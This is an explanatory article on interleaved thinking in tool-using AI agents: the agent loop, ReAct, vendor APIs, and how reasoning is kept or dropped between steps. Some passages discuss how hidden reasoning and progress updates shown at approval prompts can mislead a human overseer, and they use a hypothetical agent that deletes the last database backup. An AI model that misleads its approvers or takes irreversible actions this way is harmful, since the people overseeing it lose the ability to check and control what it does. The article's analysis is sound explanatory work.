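# Interleaved thinking between tool calls in AI agents

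## Tool-using agents and where their reasoning used to happen

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions as well as writing text. Software around the model lets it search the web, run commands, edit files or query a database, and the model uses the results to choose its next action. In interleaved thinking, the model writes out new reasoning after receiving a result and before acting again. The practice is recent in commercial products. As late as February 2025, one leading model reasoned at length before its first action, then did not reason again until the user's next message, no matter how many actions it took in between.

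### How an agent runs

A language model produces only text. To act on anything, it writes a tool call, a structured request to run something outside itself, and a separate program, the harness, carries out the request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model receives the prompt as tokens, which are integers that each stand for an entry in a fixed vocabulary, typically a word or part of one. It generates more tokens, and the software converts them back into text. If that text contains a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output (the tool result) to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. If the text is a message to the user with no tool call, the loop ends.

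The model's only record of earlier calls is what the prompt contains. *The agent loop*, GitHub's documentation for its Copilot command-line agent, describes each pass through the loop as exactly one call to the model. Each call includes the full history of messages, tool calls and results.

Anthropic gives a worked example in the November 2026 documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The model first calls a tool to run the test suite, and three tests fail. It then reads the source file and the test file. In the third step it edits the source and runs the tests again, and all three pass. In the fourth it reports that the bug is fixed and stops. The agent had no information at the start about which tests were failing or why.

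A step is one cycle of this kind, consisting of any thinking, a tool call and its result. A turn is everything the agent does between one user message and the next. Usage of "turn" varies. Anthropic's Agent SDK pages call each pass a "turn", so the example above has four, while Bolin uses the word for everything from the user's message to the agent's reply. *Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation of reasoning in its models (as of 25 November 2026), also counts a complete tool-use loop as one turn. The wider sense is more useful here because the end of a turn is when control returns to the user.

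The loop doesn't limit the number of steps in a turn unless a developer sets a cap. Listing the files in a folder might take one or two tool calls, while restructuring a module can take dozens. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. But the agent is limited by the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one query, including both input and output. Every tool result lengthens the prompt, so a long turn can fill the window.

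If a model reasons only at the start of a 300-step turn, it chooses the last action without having reasoned about any of the 299 previous results.

### Alternating thoughts and actions by prompting

The idea of reasoning between actions is older than the models that now do it by default. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) started from the example of someone cooking, and wanted language models to reason in the same way. Between actions, a cook keeps track of progress (everything is cut, so heat the water), adjusts the plan (no salt, so use soy sauce) and notices when to look something up.

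At time *t*, an agent has a context *c*ₜ, which contains everything it has observed and done so far, and it picks an action from a set *A*. ReAct enlarges that set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An action from *L* is called a thought. The thought is added to the context, which becomes *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, thought), so later actions can depend on it. It doesn't change anything in the outside world or return an observation.

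For the main experiments, Yao and colleagues used Google's PaLM-540B without further training and put one to six worked examples in the prompt for it to imitate. In the question-answering examples, a thought came before every action. In tasks that required many actions, thoughts appeared only occasionally, and their placement was left to the model.

Two of the tests, HotpotQA and Fever, used a simple interface to Wikipedia. HotpotQA questions require facts from two or more articles, and Fever involves judging whether Wikipedia supports a given claim.

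| Prompting method | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | Fever, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Best mix of ReAct and repeated reasoning-only attempts | 35.1 | 64.6 |

ReAct beat acting alone by about two points on each test, but on HotpotQA it did slightly worse than reasoning without tools. To see why, the team labelled 200 HotpotQA attempts by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the reasoning-only method's failures and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors, including loops in which the model repeated the same thought and action, caused 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% for the reasoning-only method. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful and disrupted the model's reasoning. Access to real results therefore kept the model from inventing facts, but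 it still often reasoned badly about what it found.

ReAct did much better on tasks that consist mainly of actions. It beat other researchers' imitation and reinforcement learning systems by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, and by 10 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. One illustration shows an agent playing the household game without writing thoughts. It looks for a pepper shaker at a sink and goes on acting as though one were there, even though the game's reply, which remains in its context, showed that there was none.

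*ReAct* credited the gains to the interleaved reasoning, but *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that. In one experiment on ALFWorld, the worked examples presented their reasoning as a chain of thought instead of interleaving it with the actions. All the GPT models tested did significantly better with this format than with ReAct's, and Claude did only slightly worse. Success rates also stayed level or rose when the thoughts contained weaker or even irrelevant guidance. If irrelevant thoughts work as well as relevant ones, the model probably wasn't using their content to decide what to do.

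That is a serious objection to ReAct as a prompting technique. Its implications for later systems are less clear, because the models tested were copying a format from a handful of examples and had not been trained to reason between actions. Yao and colleagues had already found some evidence that such training may matter. When they prompted two smaller versions of PaLM with examples, ReAct was the worst of four methods on HotpotQA. After fine-tuning on 3,000 successful attempts, it was the best of the four, and the tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat the 62-billion-parameter model prompted with any of the four methods.

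The field moved in the same direction. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces a shift from prompting, which used many tokens and was brittle on long tasks, to supervised training on recorded tool use in 2023 and 2024, and then to reinforcement learning from 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model tries whole sequences of tool calls, and training strengthens the choices that led to good outcomes. Some methods competed with interleaving, such as ReWOO, which separated planning from execution to reduce the overhead of alternating between the two.

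### Reasoning models that thought first and acted afterwards

Meanwhile, AI companies were developing reasoning models, which are language models trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of intermediate thought before answering. OpenAI released the first commercial one, o1, in late 2024, and others followed within months, including DeepSeek's R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Thinking.

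On 24 February 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) introduced a model that could either answer almost at once or reason first, in a mode called "extended thinking". Developers could set how much it reasoned, up to 128,000 tokens. In a blog note of the same title, published that day, Willison (2025) called it Anthropic's first reasoning model and remarked that Mistral and Meta's Llama were now the only big model families without one.

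Claude 3.7 Sonnet could combine extended thinking with tools, but it did all its thinking at the start of the turn. Anthropic explained in the original version of a tutorial notebook for developers that the model would think before requesting tools but not after receiving the results. It would think again only after the next user message that was not a tool result. (Anthropic's interface delivers tool results as user messages.) Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud service, AWS, whose *Differences in thinking across model versions* lists interleaved thinking as "Not supported" for this model.

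The model still had every tool result in its input and could write ordinary text alongside a tool call, but it could not do proper reasoning between tool calls. Anthropic evidently thought this was worth fixing. When it ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on TAU-bench, a simulated customer service test, it encouraged the model to write down its thoughts mid-task through a separate "planning" tool, and it raised the maximum number of steps from 30 to 100 to make room for them. Anthropic also offered developers a similar "think" tool for cases where the user's request does not contain all the information the model needs.

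### The change in April and May 2025

On 16 April 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced o3 and o4-mini, which it had trained through reinforcement learning to use tools and to reason about when to use them. In OpenAI's example, a user asks how California's summer energy use will compare with last year's. The model can search for utility data, write a program to make a forecast, draw a graph and explain the result. If a search turns up too little, the model can look at the results and try a different search. In the models' system card, the safety document released with them, OpenAI (2025) wrote that they "use tools in their chains of thought", whereas under the older arrangement the reasoning finished before the first tool ran.

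At launch, OpenAI's Responses API, the interface through which outside software calls its models, could preserve the models' reasoning around a developer's own tools. It did not yet support web search, file search or code execution inside the reasoning. OpenAI has since removed both models from ChatGPT and deprecated them in its API.

Anthropic followed five weeks later, on 22 May, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) announced a beta feature called "extended thinking with tool use", which let the models alternate between thinking and using tools. Developers had to turn it on themselves. In his notes on the release, Willison pointed out that they did this with a request header, a short setting sent with each request to the model, named interleaved-thinking-2025-05-14.

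We can learn little about how much the feature helped from the scores Anthropic published at launch. Opus 4's main coding scores, 72.5% on SWE-bench and 43.2% on Terminal-bench, came from runs without extended thinking. On TAU-bench, Anthropic used extended thinking with tools, but it also prompted the models to write down their thoughts as they went, and it reported no run without extended thinking for comparison. The same announcement described Opus 4 as able to sustain work over "thousands of steps", and one customer, Rakuten, had left it to restructure a codebase for seven hours. In runs that long, it matters a good deal whether a model can stop and think partway through.

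Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also adopted the practice. In November 2025, Willison (2025) quoted MiniMax, the company behind the M2 model, which called interleaved thinking "essential for LLM agents" and credited it with better planning and self-correction in long tasks. This praise is weak evidence because MiniMax had its own model to promote. MiniMax also complained, more informatively, that many applications were discarding M2's earlier reasoning between requests, which made the model work less well.

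Interleaved thinking had been an optional beta on Anthropic's models, but by late 2026 it was standard. According to Anthropic's *Thinking* page of 25 November 2026, it is automatic on every model that supports adaptive thinking, a mode in which the model decides when and how deeply to think. These models are Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and everything after them, including Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Models that still use the older, manual setting need the beta header, and Claude Haiku 4.5 does not support interleaving.

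Anthropic has also rewritten the tutorial notebook that once explained why Claude would not think after a tool result. In the current version, *Extended thinking with tool use* (Albert, 2025), Sonnet 5.5 advises someone hosting an outdoor dinner in Paris that evening. The model first thinks only that it needs to check the weather. After the tool returns 65 degrees and rain, it thinks again, noting that the data are sparse, with no forecast or timing, and that it should be open about that while still giving practical advice. It recommends moving the dinner indoors and lists what it could not check. Albert set the model to high effort to get this behavior reliably, since at lower settings it may skip thinking altogether on easy requests.

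The agent could not have known before the tool call that the weather report would lack a forecast. For a dinner this hardly matters. But suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space by deleting old backups, and the fourth step returns a listing which shows that one of them is the only surviving copy of a customer database. Before starting, the agent can adopt a general rule, such as checking before deleting, but it cannot weigh the deletion of that particular file because it has not yet seen the listing. If it also reasons after each result, it can judge its next action using the facts that make that action safe or dangerous, though it may use that reasoning merely to get on with the task rather than to be careful.

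## How a model thinks between tool calls

In May 2026 MiniMax published a formal definition of interleaved thinking in a technical report on its open-weight models, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). It represents a trajectory, the full record of an agent's work on a task, as a repeating sequence:

τ = (*r*₁, *a*₁, *o*₁, *r*₂, *a*₂, *o*₂, …, *r*ₙ, *a*ₙ, *o*ₙ)

Each *r* is a segment of reasoning, each *a* is an action such as a tool call, and each *o* is an observation, meaning whatever the tool returned. The model's input for each segment of reasoning includes everything before that segment. For *r*₃, that includes the user's request, the first two segments of reasoning, both actions and both observations.

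MiniMax contrasts this with two other arrangements. One is up-front thinking, where all the reasoning comes before the first action. In the other, which MiniMax calls stateless reasoning, the model thinks before every action, but the software first deletes its earlier reasoning. The three arrangements give the model different material to work with when it chooses its third action:

| Arrangement | Already in the input | Written just before the third action |
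|---|---|---|
| Up-front thinking | *r*₁, *a*₁, *o*₁, *a*₂, *o*₂ | nothing |
| Earlier reasoning deleted | *a*₁, *o*₁, *a*₂, *o*₂ | *r*₃ |
| Interleaved thinking | *r*₁, *a*₁, *o*₁, *r*₂, *a*₂, *o*₂ | *r*₃ |

In the second row, the context contains the model's earlier actions and their results, but not the reasoning behind those actions. If the model ruled out one cause of a bug at the first step, it may have to rule out the same cause again at the third.

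The harness controls which of these applies, because it builds the model's input. Let *H*ₜ be the history that the model receives at step *t*. With interleaved thinking, the next history is

*H*ₜ₊₁ = *H*ₜ ⊕ (*r*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ⊕ *o*ₜ

where ⊕ means "add to the end". If the harness leaves out *r*ₜ, the result is the second row of the table.

MiniMax also describes each step as a loop of planning, acting and reflecting on the result. But the formula has only one segment of reasoning between a result and the next action, so the model has to use it for both reflecting and planning. The format doesn't specify how much of each the model does.

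MiniMax trained M2 to follow this pattern, whereas *ReAct* relied on examples in the prompt. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes fine-tuning on trajectories in which reasoning alternates with actions and observations, instead of the usual single block of reasoning per problem. MiniMax generated these trajectories in bulk and kept the ones that scored well.

### One task, request by request

Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows*, part of its late-2026 documentation, shows how a model handles a small task with and without interleaved thinking. A user asks for the total revenue from selling 150 units at $50 each, and how that compares with the company's average monthly revenue. The model has a calculator and a database query tool.

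The harness first sends the model the user's question, a description of each tool and the thinking settings. The model returns a list of blocks in the order it produced them. Here the list contains a thinking block, followed by a tool call with the tool's name, its input (150 * 50) and an ID.

The harness runs the calculator and sends a second request, which repeats the whole first request and adds two messages. One is the model's response, copied exactly, including the thinking block. The other contains the result, 7500, labelled with the number of the call that produced it. The third request extends the second in the same way.

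| Request | New in the request | Response without interleaving | Response with interleaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question | Thinking block that plans the multiplication and the database check, then the calculator call | Thinking block that plans only the multiplication, then the calculator call |
| 2 | Response 1 and the result, 7500 | Database query | Thinking block that notes the $7,500 and the need to query the database, then the query |
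| 3 | Response 2 and the result, 5200 | Final answer | Thinking block that works out a 44% increase, then the final answer |

Both versions take three requests, make the same two tool calls and reach the same answer, that $7,500 is 44% above the average. Anthropic points out that a model can chain tool calls without interleaving, and that interleaving changes where the thinking blocks appear. Without interleaving, the model plans both tool calls in its first thinking block because it will not get another, whereas interleaving lets it plan one call at a time.

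In the second thinking block, the model only records a number and names the next step. The third is more useful because the model compares two figures it didn't have when the turn began. In the version without interleaving, the model has to write "44%" directly into its answer. The figure is correct, but Anthropic made up the example to illustrate the format, so it doesn't show how often a real model would get it right.

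"Between tool calls" is also slightly imprecise, since a model can request several calls in one response. In one of Albert's test runs, someone planning an outdoor technology meetup in London asks whether to move it indoors and how to open the talk. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reasons that the weather and the news are unrelated, so it can fetch both at once. Its response has one thinking block, a short text and two tool calls. The model thinks again only after the harness returns both results together, and it then notes that the weather report gives current conditions, not tomorrow's forecast. It couldn't consider the weather before requesting the news. That is harmless for two lookups, but it would matter if the second call deleted something and the first call's result showed why it shouldn't be deleted.

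### What starts the thinking

In Claude's older manual mode, the developer switched thinking on and set a token budget. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* gives a minimum of 1,024 tokens and describes the budget as a target, so the model may use far fewer tokens. Normally the budget must be smaller than the length limit for a single response. With interleaving it can be larger, because it covers all the thinking blocks in a turn, and a turn can involve many responses.

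Thinking between tool calls required the beta header as well as a thinking budget. In manual mode, the header still works on Sonnet 4.6, but Opus 4.6 can think between tool calls only in adaptive mode. Anthropic's API accepts the header for any model and ignores it where it has no effect, so a developer could send it to Claude Haiku 4.5, get no error and wrongly assume that the model was thinking after each tool result.

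Claude Opus 4.7 and later models reject manual budgets and use adaptive thinking. The model decides on each request whether to think, even when the request only delivers a tool result. Developers can influence this through the effort setting, which has up to five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking* (late 2026), the default is high on most models and medium on Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. At low effort the model skips thinking on simple tasks, and at max it is most likely to think and has no limit on how long it thinks.

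No effort level guarantees that the model will think at a given step. Anthropic says the model typically does most of its reasoning on the first request after a user's message. On later requests that only process tool results, it can skip thinking even at max effort, and it tends to think less per request as a conversation gets longer. So some of the *r*'s in the formula above may be empty, especially late in a long task.

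Albert saw this even at xhigh effort, the second-highest level. One of his demonstrations needed a thinking block, and his code tries up to three times to get one because Sonnet 5.5 occasionally skips thinking.

OpenAI's models have no thinking budget or beta header. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, which covers models up to GPT-6.2, names GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as examples of models that support interleaved thinking. OpenAI defines the term a little more broadly than Anthropic does, so that it includes both thinking between tool calls and writing visible text before and between stretches of thinking. The model returns its reasoning in units called reasoning items, which correspond to Claude's thinking blocks.

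The main control is again called effort, and its values run from "none" to "max", though few models accept all of them. OpenAI says its models also reason adaptively at every setting, using fewer tokens on simple tasks and thinking harder about complex ones. The defaults have moved towards more reasoning. GPT-5.1 defaulted to "none", according to OpenAI's guide to that model, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol default to "medium". GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol don't accept "none" at all. OpenAI says only that a model "is able to think in between tool calls", not that it will do so after every result.

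The GPT-6 models can also depart from the strict order of the formula. Normally the model waits for the result after a tool call. Asynchronous tool calling, which OpenAI lists among the new features of the GPT-6 family, lets a developer mark a tool as one that may finish later. While that tool is running, the model can continue reasoning, call other tools or answer independent parts of the request. Some of its reasoning after an action therefore happens before the result arrives and cannot take it into account.

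### What a developer can see

Neither company lets developers read the raw reasoning of its current models. Each Claude thinking block has a text field and a signature field, and the signature contains the full reasoning in encrypted form. The harness sends the signature back with the next request, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it so that the model can read its earlier reasoning. The text field is either empty or contains a summary. According to Anthropic's documentation of 25 November 2026, a different model writes this summary, and the model doing the thinking never receives it.

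Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models return summaries of their thinking by default. Opus 4.7 and every model released since, including Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, return thinking blocks with an empty text field unless the developer asks for a summary. The model does the same thinking and Anthropic charges the same for it, but the answer starts to arrive sooner. Developers can't reliably get around this by asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer, because several recent models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, may refuse. The interface labels these refusals "reasoning_extraction".

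OpenAI similarly keeps the reasoning text hidden and provides summaries only to developers who request them, some of whom must first verify their organization. If a developer chooses not to store responses on OpenAI's servers, the reasoning items include an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the developer can send back with later requests. Both companies report how many tokens of each response were used for reasoning. In an example from Anthropic, reasoning used 312 of the 348 tokens, so the developer can't read about nine-tenths of the output they pay for.

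Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as M2 on their own hardware can see every token it generates, including its reasoning. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* lists easier debugging from a readable reasoning trace as a benefit of interleaved thinking.

Developers can use progress updates to show users what an agent is doing. On Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and a few related models, Claude can write a short note before a tool call about what it has just found and what it will do next. Anthropic says explicitly that these updates are not interleaved thinking. They can appear whether or not the model has reasoned since the last result, and one setting on Sonnet 5.5 turns off up-front thinking but keeps the updates.

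Confusingly, progress updates also arrive as thinking blocks. What a developer sees depends on the display setting:

| Display setting | Reasoning | Progress updates |
|---|---|---|
| "omitted", the default on these models | Empty block | Empty block |
| "updates", in beta | Empty block | Summary text |
| "summarized" | Summary text | Summary text |

Only the middle setting separates the two, and it does so imperfectly because a progress update can come back empty under any setting. Anthropic suggests checking for thinking blocks to confirm that thinking was active, but this check can mislead on models that write progress updates, since a block before a tool call may contain only a note to the user.

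OpenAI separates its equivalent further from the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends that developers label intermediate messages "commentary" and the completed answer "final_answer". The intermediate messages may not reflect any reasoning. A sample instruction in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* tells the model to send the user an update before writing anything in its "analysis channel", where it reasons. Such an update can state what the model intends to do, but it can't report the results of the reasoning that follows.

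### Approving a step

Some harnesses pause before certain tool calls and ask a person for permission. With Claude and GPT models, the text above the "approve" button is at best a summary of the model's reasoning and often a progress update, so the person might mistake it for the reasoning itself.

Anthropic gives an example in which a user reports that a login test fails after the software has been running for an hour. Before editing auth.py, the model writes, "Confirmed the retry path never refreshes the expired token," and says it will now insert the missing refresh call. This is helpful, but the user can't tell from this message how the model confirmed the cause. It may have reproduced the failure, or only read the code and found a likely explanation. The user would need to look at the earlier tool calls and their results to find out.

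The developer also receives only a summary of the update, usually a sentence or two, while the model gets its full note back on the next request. Summaries of reasoning can lose useful details too. Anthropic says that they preserve the key ideas, but a passing doubt about whether a file is safe to overwrite might not count as one, even though someone approving the step would want to know about it.

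The model writes at most one update before each tool call and may skip it. Anthropic reports that the model writes fewer updates at higher effort and in long chains of calls. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* advises developers who see little or no text between tool calls to ask the model for updates. When the model skips an update, it may still have reasoned at length in a block that nobody outside Anthropic can read.

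OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* includes a sample prompt reminding the model that its commentary is collapsed once the final answer appears, so a person reviewing the work afterwards may have to look for the updates. Another sample prompt instructs the model to keep working without supervision but to stop and check with the user before irreversible or destructive actions. If the model follows that instruction, the user gets a question written for them. The question is still the model's own account of the situation, and the user gets it only if the model recognizes the action as irreversible or destructive.

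The tool call is the most reliable thing on the screen, because the harness needs the exact command, file contents or database query to run it. The harness also has the full results of every tool it has run. A person deciding whether to approve a deletion should read the command and the listing it is based on, and treat any explanation as a guide to what to check.

### Reading a result without reasoning about it

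When a model skips thinking after a tool result, it still reads the result. A language model generates its output one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. With thinking, the probability of a particular stretch of reasoning followed by a particular action is

P(*r*ₜ, *a*ₜ | *H*ₜ) = P(*r*ₜ | *H*ₜ) × P(*a*ₜ | *H*ₜ, *r*ₜ)

The model first writes reasoning based on the history *H*ₜ, then chooses an action based on both the history and that reasoning. Without thinking, it chooses the action from P(*a*ₜ | *H*ₜ). In both cases, *H*ₜ includes the latest tool result. In the revenue example, the model without interleaving correctly compares $7,500 with $5,200, a figure it could only have got from the database.

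A model that doesn't think between tool calls writes nothing between receiving a result and acting on it. Anthropic describes a model that answers in a single pass as having no scratch work, no checking and no way to change its approach partway through. This hardly matters for the revenue question, since the sum is easy. But suppose the database had returned 52 because it stored revenue in hundreds of dollars. A model that thinks first can write that 52 looks far too low, consider why, and query the table's units before answering. A model that doesn't think might still notice the problem, but it would have to act on it immediately, in its next tool call or the first words of its answer.

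A response without a thinking block can still contain reasoning, because a model can reason in ordinary text. *ReAct* relied on this. OpenAI likewise suggested instructing GPT-5.1, when its reasoning is set to "none", to plan extensively before each function call and reflect extensively on the results of earlier ones, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes prompting guide for GPT-5.1*. This reasoning is visible, and the next action can depend on it just as it would on a thinking block. But Anthropic says that on Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and several other recent Claude models, reasoning between tool calls always appears in thinking blocks. So if one of these models returns a tool call with no thinking block before it, it wrote no reasoning about the previous result.

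If the agent deleting old backups skips thinking after it receives the file listing, it may well still avoid deleting the last copy of the customer database, because the warning is in its input. But it will choose its next command without first writing down what the warning means for that command.

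## How earlier reasoning is carried to later steps

A language model keeps nothing between requests, so at step 40 of a task it can use its thinking from step 3 only if the harness sent that thinking back and the company serving the model left it in the input. The earlier thinking still in the input at a given step is called the reasoning state.

In the history formula from *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, each step adds the reasoning *r*ₜ, the action *a*ₜ and the result *o*ₜ. When the harness drops the reasoning, the formula becomes:

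*H*ₜ₊₁ = *H*ₜ ⊕ *a*ₜ ⊕ *o*ₜ

The harness removes reasoning from the history at every step, so by step 40 up to 39 segments are missing, though every action and result remains. MiniMax argues that the model drifts from its earlier understanding as it works out the same conclusions again.

### A constraint noticed at step 3

Suppose the agent clearing old backups finds two copies of the customer database, A and B, in a listing at step 2. At step 3 it runs an integrity check, which reports that B is corrupt. The model reasons that A is the only usable copy, so it must not delete A. It spends the next 36 steps removing logs and temporary files. At step 40 it needs to free another 20 gigabytes, and A is the largest file left.

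| In the model's input at step 40 | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Listing from step 2, showing A and B | Yes | Yes |
| Check from step 3, reporting that B is corrupt | Yes | Yes |
| Thinking from step 3: A is the only usable copy, so keep it | Yes | No |

The model that has lost its reasoning still has the evidence, but to reach the same conclusion it has to connect two results out of about forty. It may not try, because a listing with two copies of a database suggests that one can be deleted. If it also skips thinking at step 40, it has to make the connection without writing anything down. A model that skips thinking but keeps its earlier reasoning still has the sentence about A in its context.

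Keeping the reasoning doesn't guarantee a good decision. The model might overlook a sentence it wrote 37 steps ago. It might also have misread the check at step 3 and concluded that A was the corrupt copy. That mistake would then stay in its input, while a model that had to look again might have caught it. Anthropic says that preserving thinking has no negative effect on performance, but gives no figures with that statement.

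An agent can preserve an important constraint by writing it outside its thinking, such as in a notes file or a message to the user. These stay in the history even when the harness drops the reasoning.

### What each company keeps

Current models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek can use their earlier reasoning after each tool result within a turn, as long as the harness passes it back. The three companies differ more in how they handle that reasoning when the user sends a new message.

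As of 25 November 2026, Anthropic requires the harness to return every thinking block from Claude's current tool-use turn, complete and unmodified, together with the tool call it accompanied. Within the latest response, the harness can't edit, reorder or leave out part of a run of consecutive blocks. Each block has a signature that lets Anthropic's servers check that Claude produced it. If the harness received a block with an empty text field, the servers ignore any text a developer later adds there. A developer who wants to add a warning therefore has to put it in an instruction or a message rather than in a thinking block.

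Whether thinking is kept after a turn ends depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models, Haiku 5.5, and all the Fable and Mythos models keep the thinking from every earlier turn. Older Opus and Sonnet models, and Haiku models up to 4.5, keep only the current turn's thinking. Once the user sends a message that isn't a tool result, Anthropic's servers remove all previous thinking for these models, even if the harness returned it. Anthropic advises developers to send all thinking back in either case and let the servers filter it. Developers can override either default with a separate setting.

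As of 18 November 2026, OpenAI lets developers either store the conversation on its servers and refer to it by an ID, or send the history back themselves. Developers who send it themselves should return every item in the model's output, including the reasoning items, which now include their encrypted contents by default. In June 2026, when OpenAI recommended GPT-5.5, its *Reasoning models* told developers who didn't store responses to ask for the encrypted contents in every request, without which they had no usable reasoning to send back.

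OpenAI's treatment of earlier turns has changed as well. In its June guide, OpenAI asked developers to send all reasoning items since the last user message, and it illustrated a conversation in which the model's earlier reasoning was discarded. In *Responses API Context Management*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an OpenAI tutorial as saying that reasoning from older turns would not reach the model even if a developer sent it. Newer models have a reasoning.context setting, whose value "all_turns" gives the model whatever earlier reasoning the harness has supplied. OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, lists two other values in *ReasoningContext*, "current_turn", which limits the model to reasoning from the turn in progress, and "auto", which uses the model's default. According to OpenRouter, only GPT-5.6 and newer models support the setting.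 A developer whose agent depends on reasoning from earlier turns would be wise to choose "all_turns" explicitly.

OpenAI has not always passed returned reasoning items to the model. According to the June guide, its systems ignore items that aren't relevant to the developer's functions. Developers can't check an item's relevance by reading it, because the items are encrypted.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, has twice changed its rule for when a model's earlier reasoning is discarded. Its R1 model discarded its reasoning when the next round of messages arrived. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that copying this rule for tool use made the model reason through the entire problem again for each tool call. V3.2 keeps its reasoning when tool results arrive and discards it when the user sends a new message, but the tool calls and their results stay in the history.

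That still wasted work, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), because the model had to reconstruct its understanding of the problem from scratch after every new user message. V4 has a context window of a million tokens, compared with 128,000 for V3.2, and it keeps all its reasoning for the whole conversation when tools are in use. Without tools, it still drops the reasoning from earlier turns. For the V4 models, the API returns an error if a request includes tools but the harness has left out earlier reasoning, according to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* (as of 25 August 2026).

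In DeepSeek's example, a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou and then, in a second message, about Guangzhou. In the first turn, the model calls a tool to get today's date and reasons that tomorrow is 20 April 2026. In the second, it reasons that it already knows the date and calls the weather tool without looking it up again. The model could also have found the date in the old tool result, so keeping the reasoning saves little here, but it would save much more if the first turn had been a long investigation.

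| Model | Between tool results | After a new user message |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 5.5 and later, all Fable and Mythos models | Keeps reasoning | Keeps reasoning |
| Older Claude models | Keeps reasoning | Loses reasoning |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and later | Keeps reasoning | Depends on reasoning.context |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Keeps reasoning | Loses reasoning |
| DeepSeek-V4, with tools | Keeps reasoning | Keeps reasoning |

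These are defaults, and they assume that the harness returns the reasoning.

The last column matters when an agent stops to ask permission. For example, an agent at step 40 might ask whether it may delete A, and the user, who hasn't followed the details, might reply "yes, go ahead". On DeepSeek-V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, that reply begins a new turn and removes all the thinking from the first 40 steps, including why the agent decided to ask. When the model is about to run the command, it has the user's approval but not its earlier reservations. This doesn't happen if the harness handles the approval itself, by showing a button before it runs the tool, because the model then receives a tool result and the turn continues.

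### What breaks continuity

The simplest failure is a harness that never sends the reasoning back to the model. MiniMax (2025) reported that applications were doing this with M2 and attributed it to the interfaces. Many applications used OpenAI's Chat Completions format, which had no way to send reasoning back. Anthropic's format did, but many applications using it still left out the thinking, and MiniMax found that support was weaker for models other than Claude. MiniMax added a reasoning field to its own version of the OpenAI format and began helping companies such as OpenRouter, Ollama and Cline test their software. OpenAI says it has since stopped supporting function calls through Chat Completions on some of its newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

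Whether anyone notices that earlier reasoning is missing depends on the model's interface. In *Deepseek-v4-pro error report*, a user of an April 2026 version of the code editor Cursor complained that DeepSeek-V4 had become unusable because the API rejected requests that lacked earlier reasoning. A forum reply described this as a known limitation for people using their own API keys with DeepSeek-V4 or Kimi, another Chinese model. Cursor wasn't sending the reasoning back to the API. A reply in *How should reasoning content and encrypted reasoning content be passed in BYOK* warned that even correctly returned reasoning might go unused. When a harness failed to return reasoning to M2, the agent performed worse without an error message, and its user could easily have blamed the model.

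A harness can also send everything back but in the wrong form. Some harnesses, including Roo Code and Terminus, present tool results to the model as user messages. DeepSeek-V3.2 discards its earlier reasoning whenever a user message arrives, so in these harnesses it can lose its reasoning after every tool call. The *DeepSeek-V3.2* paper recommends turning thinking off in such harnesses. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the same advice for the newer model, which may not recognize tool results sent as user messages as tool use.

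With Claude, a developer can lose earlier reasoning in two ways without seeing an error. Anthropic's safety systems sometimes withhold part of the model's reasoning, which then arrives in a block labelled "redacted_thinking". Anthropic warns that a harness looking only for "thinking" blocks will silently drop these. Changing the thinking mode partway through a turn also produces no error, but Anthropic's servers disable thinking for that request and may strip out earlier thinking blocks. A developer who switches thinking off for a few routine steps to save money could therefore lose the reasoning from the harder steps before them.

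#### Edited history

On its newest models, Anthropic ties each thinking block to the conversation that produced it. These models are Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. When a harness sends thinking back to one of them, Anthropic's servers run a prefix check to test whether the material before each block is unchanged. If the harness has changed the system instructions, the list of tools or an earlier message, every existing block after the change fails the check, and the servers may reject the request. OpenAI also tells developers to preserve the history that produced a reasoning item.

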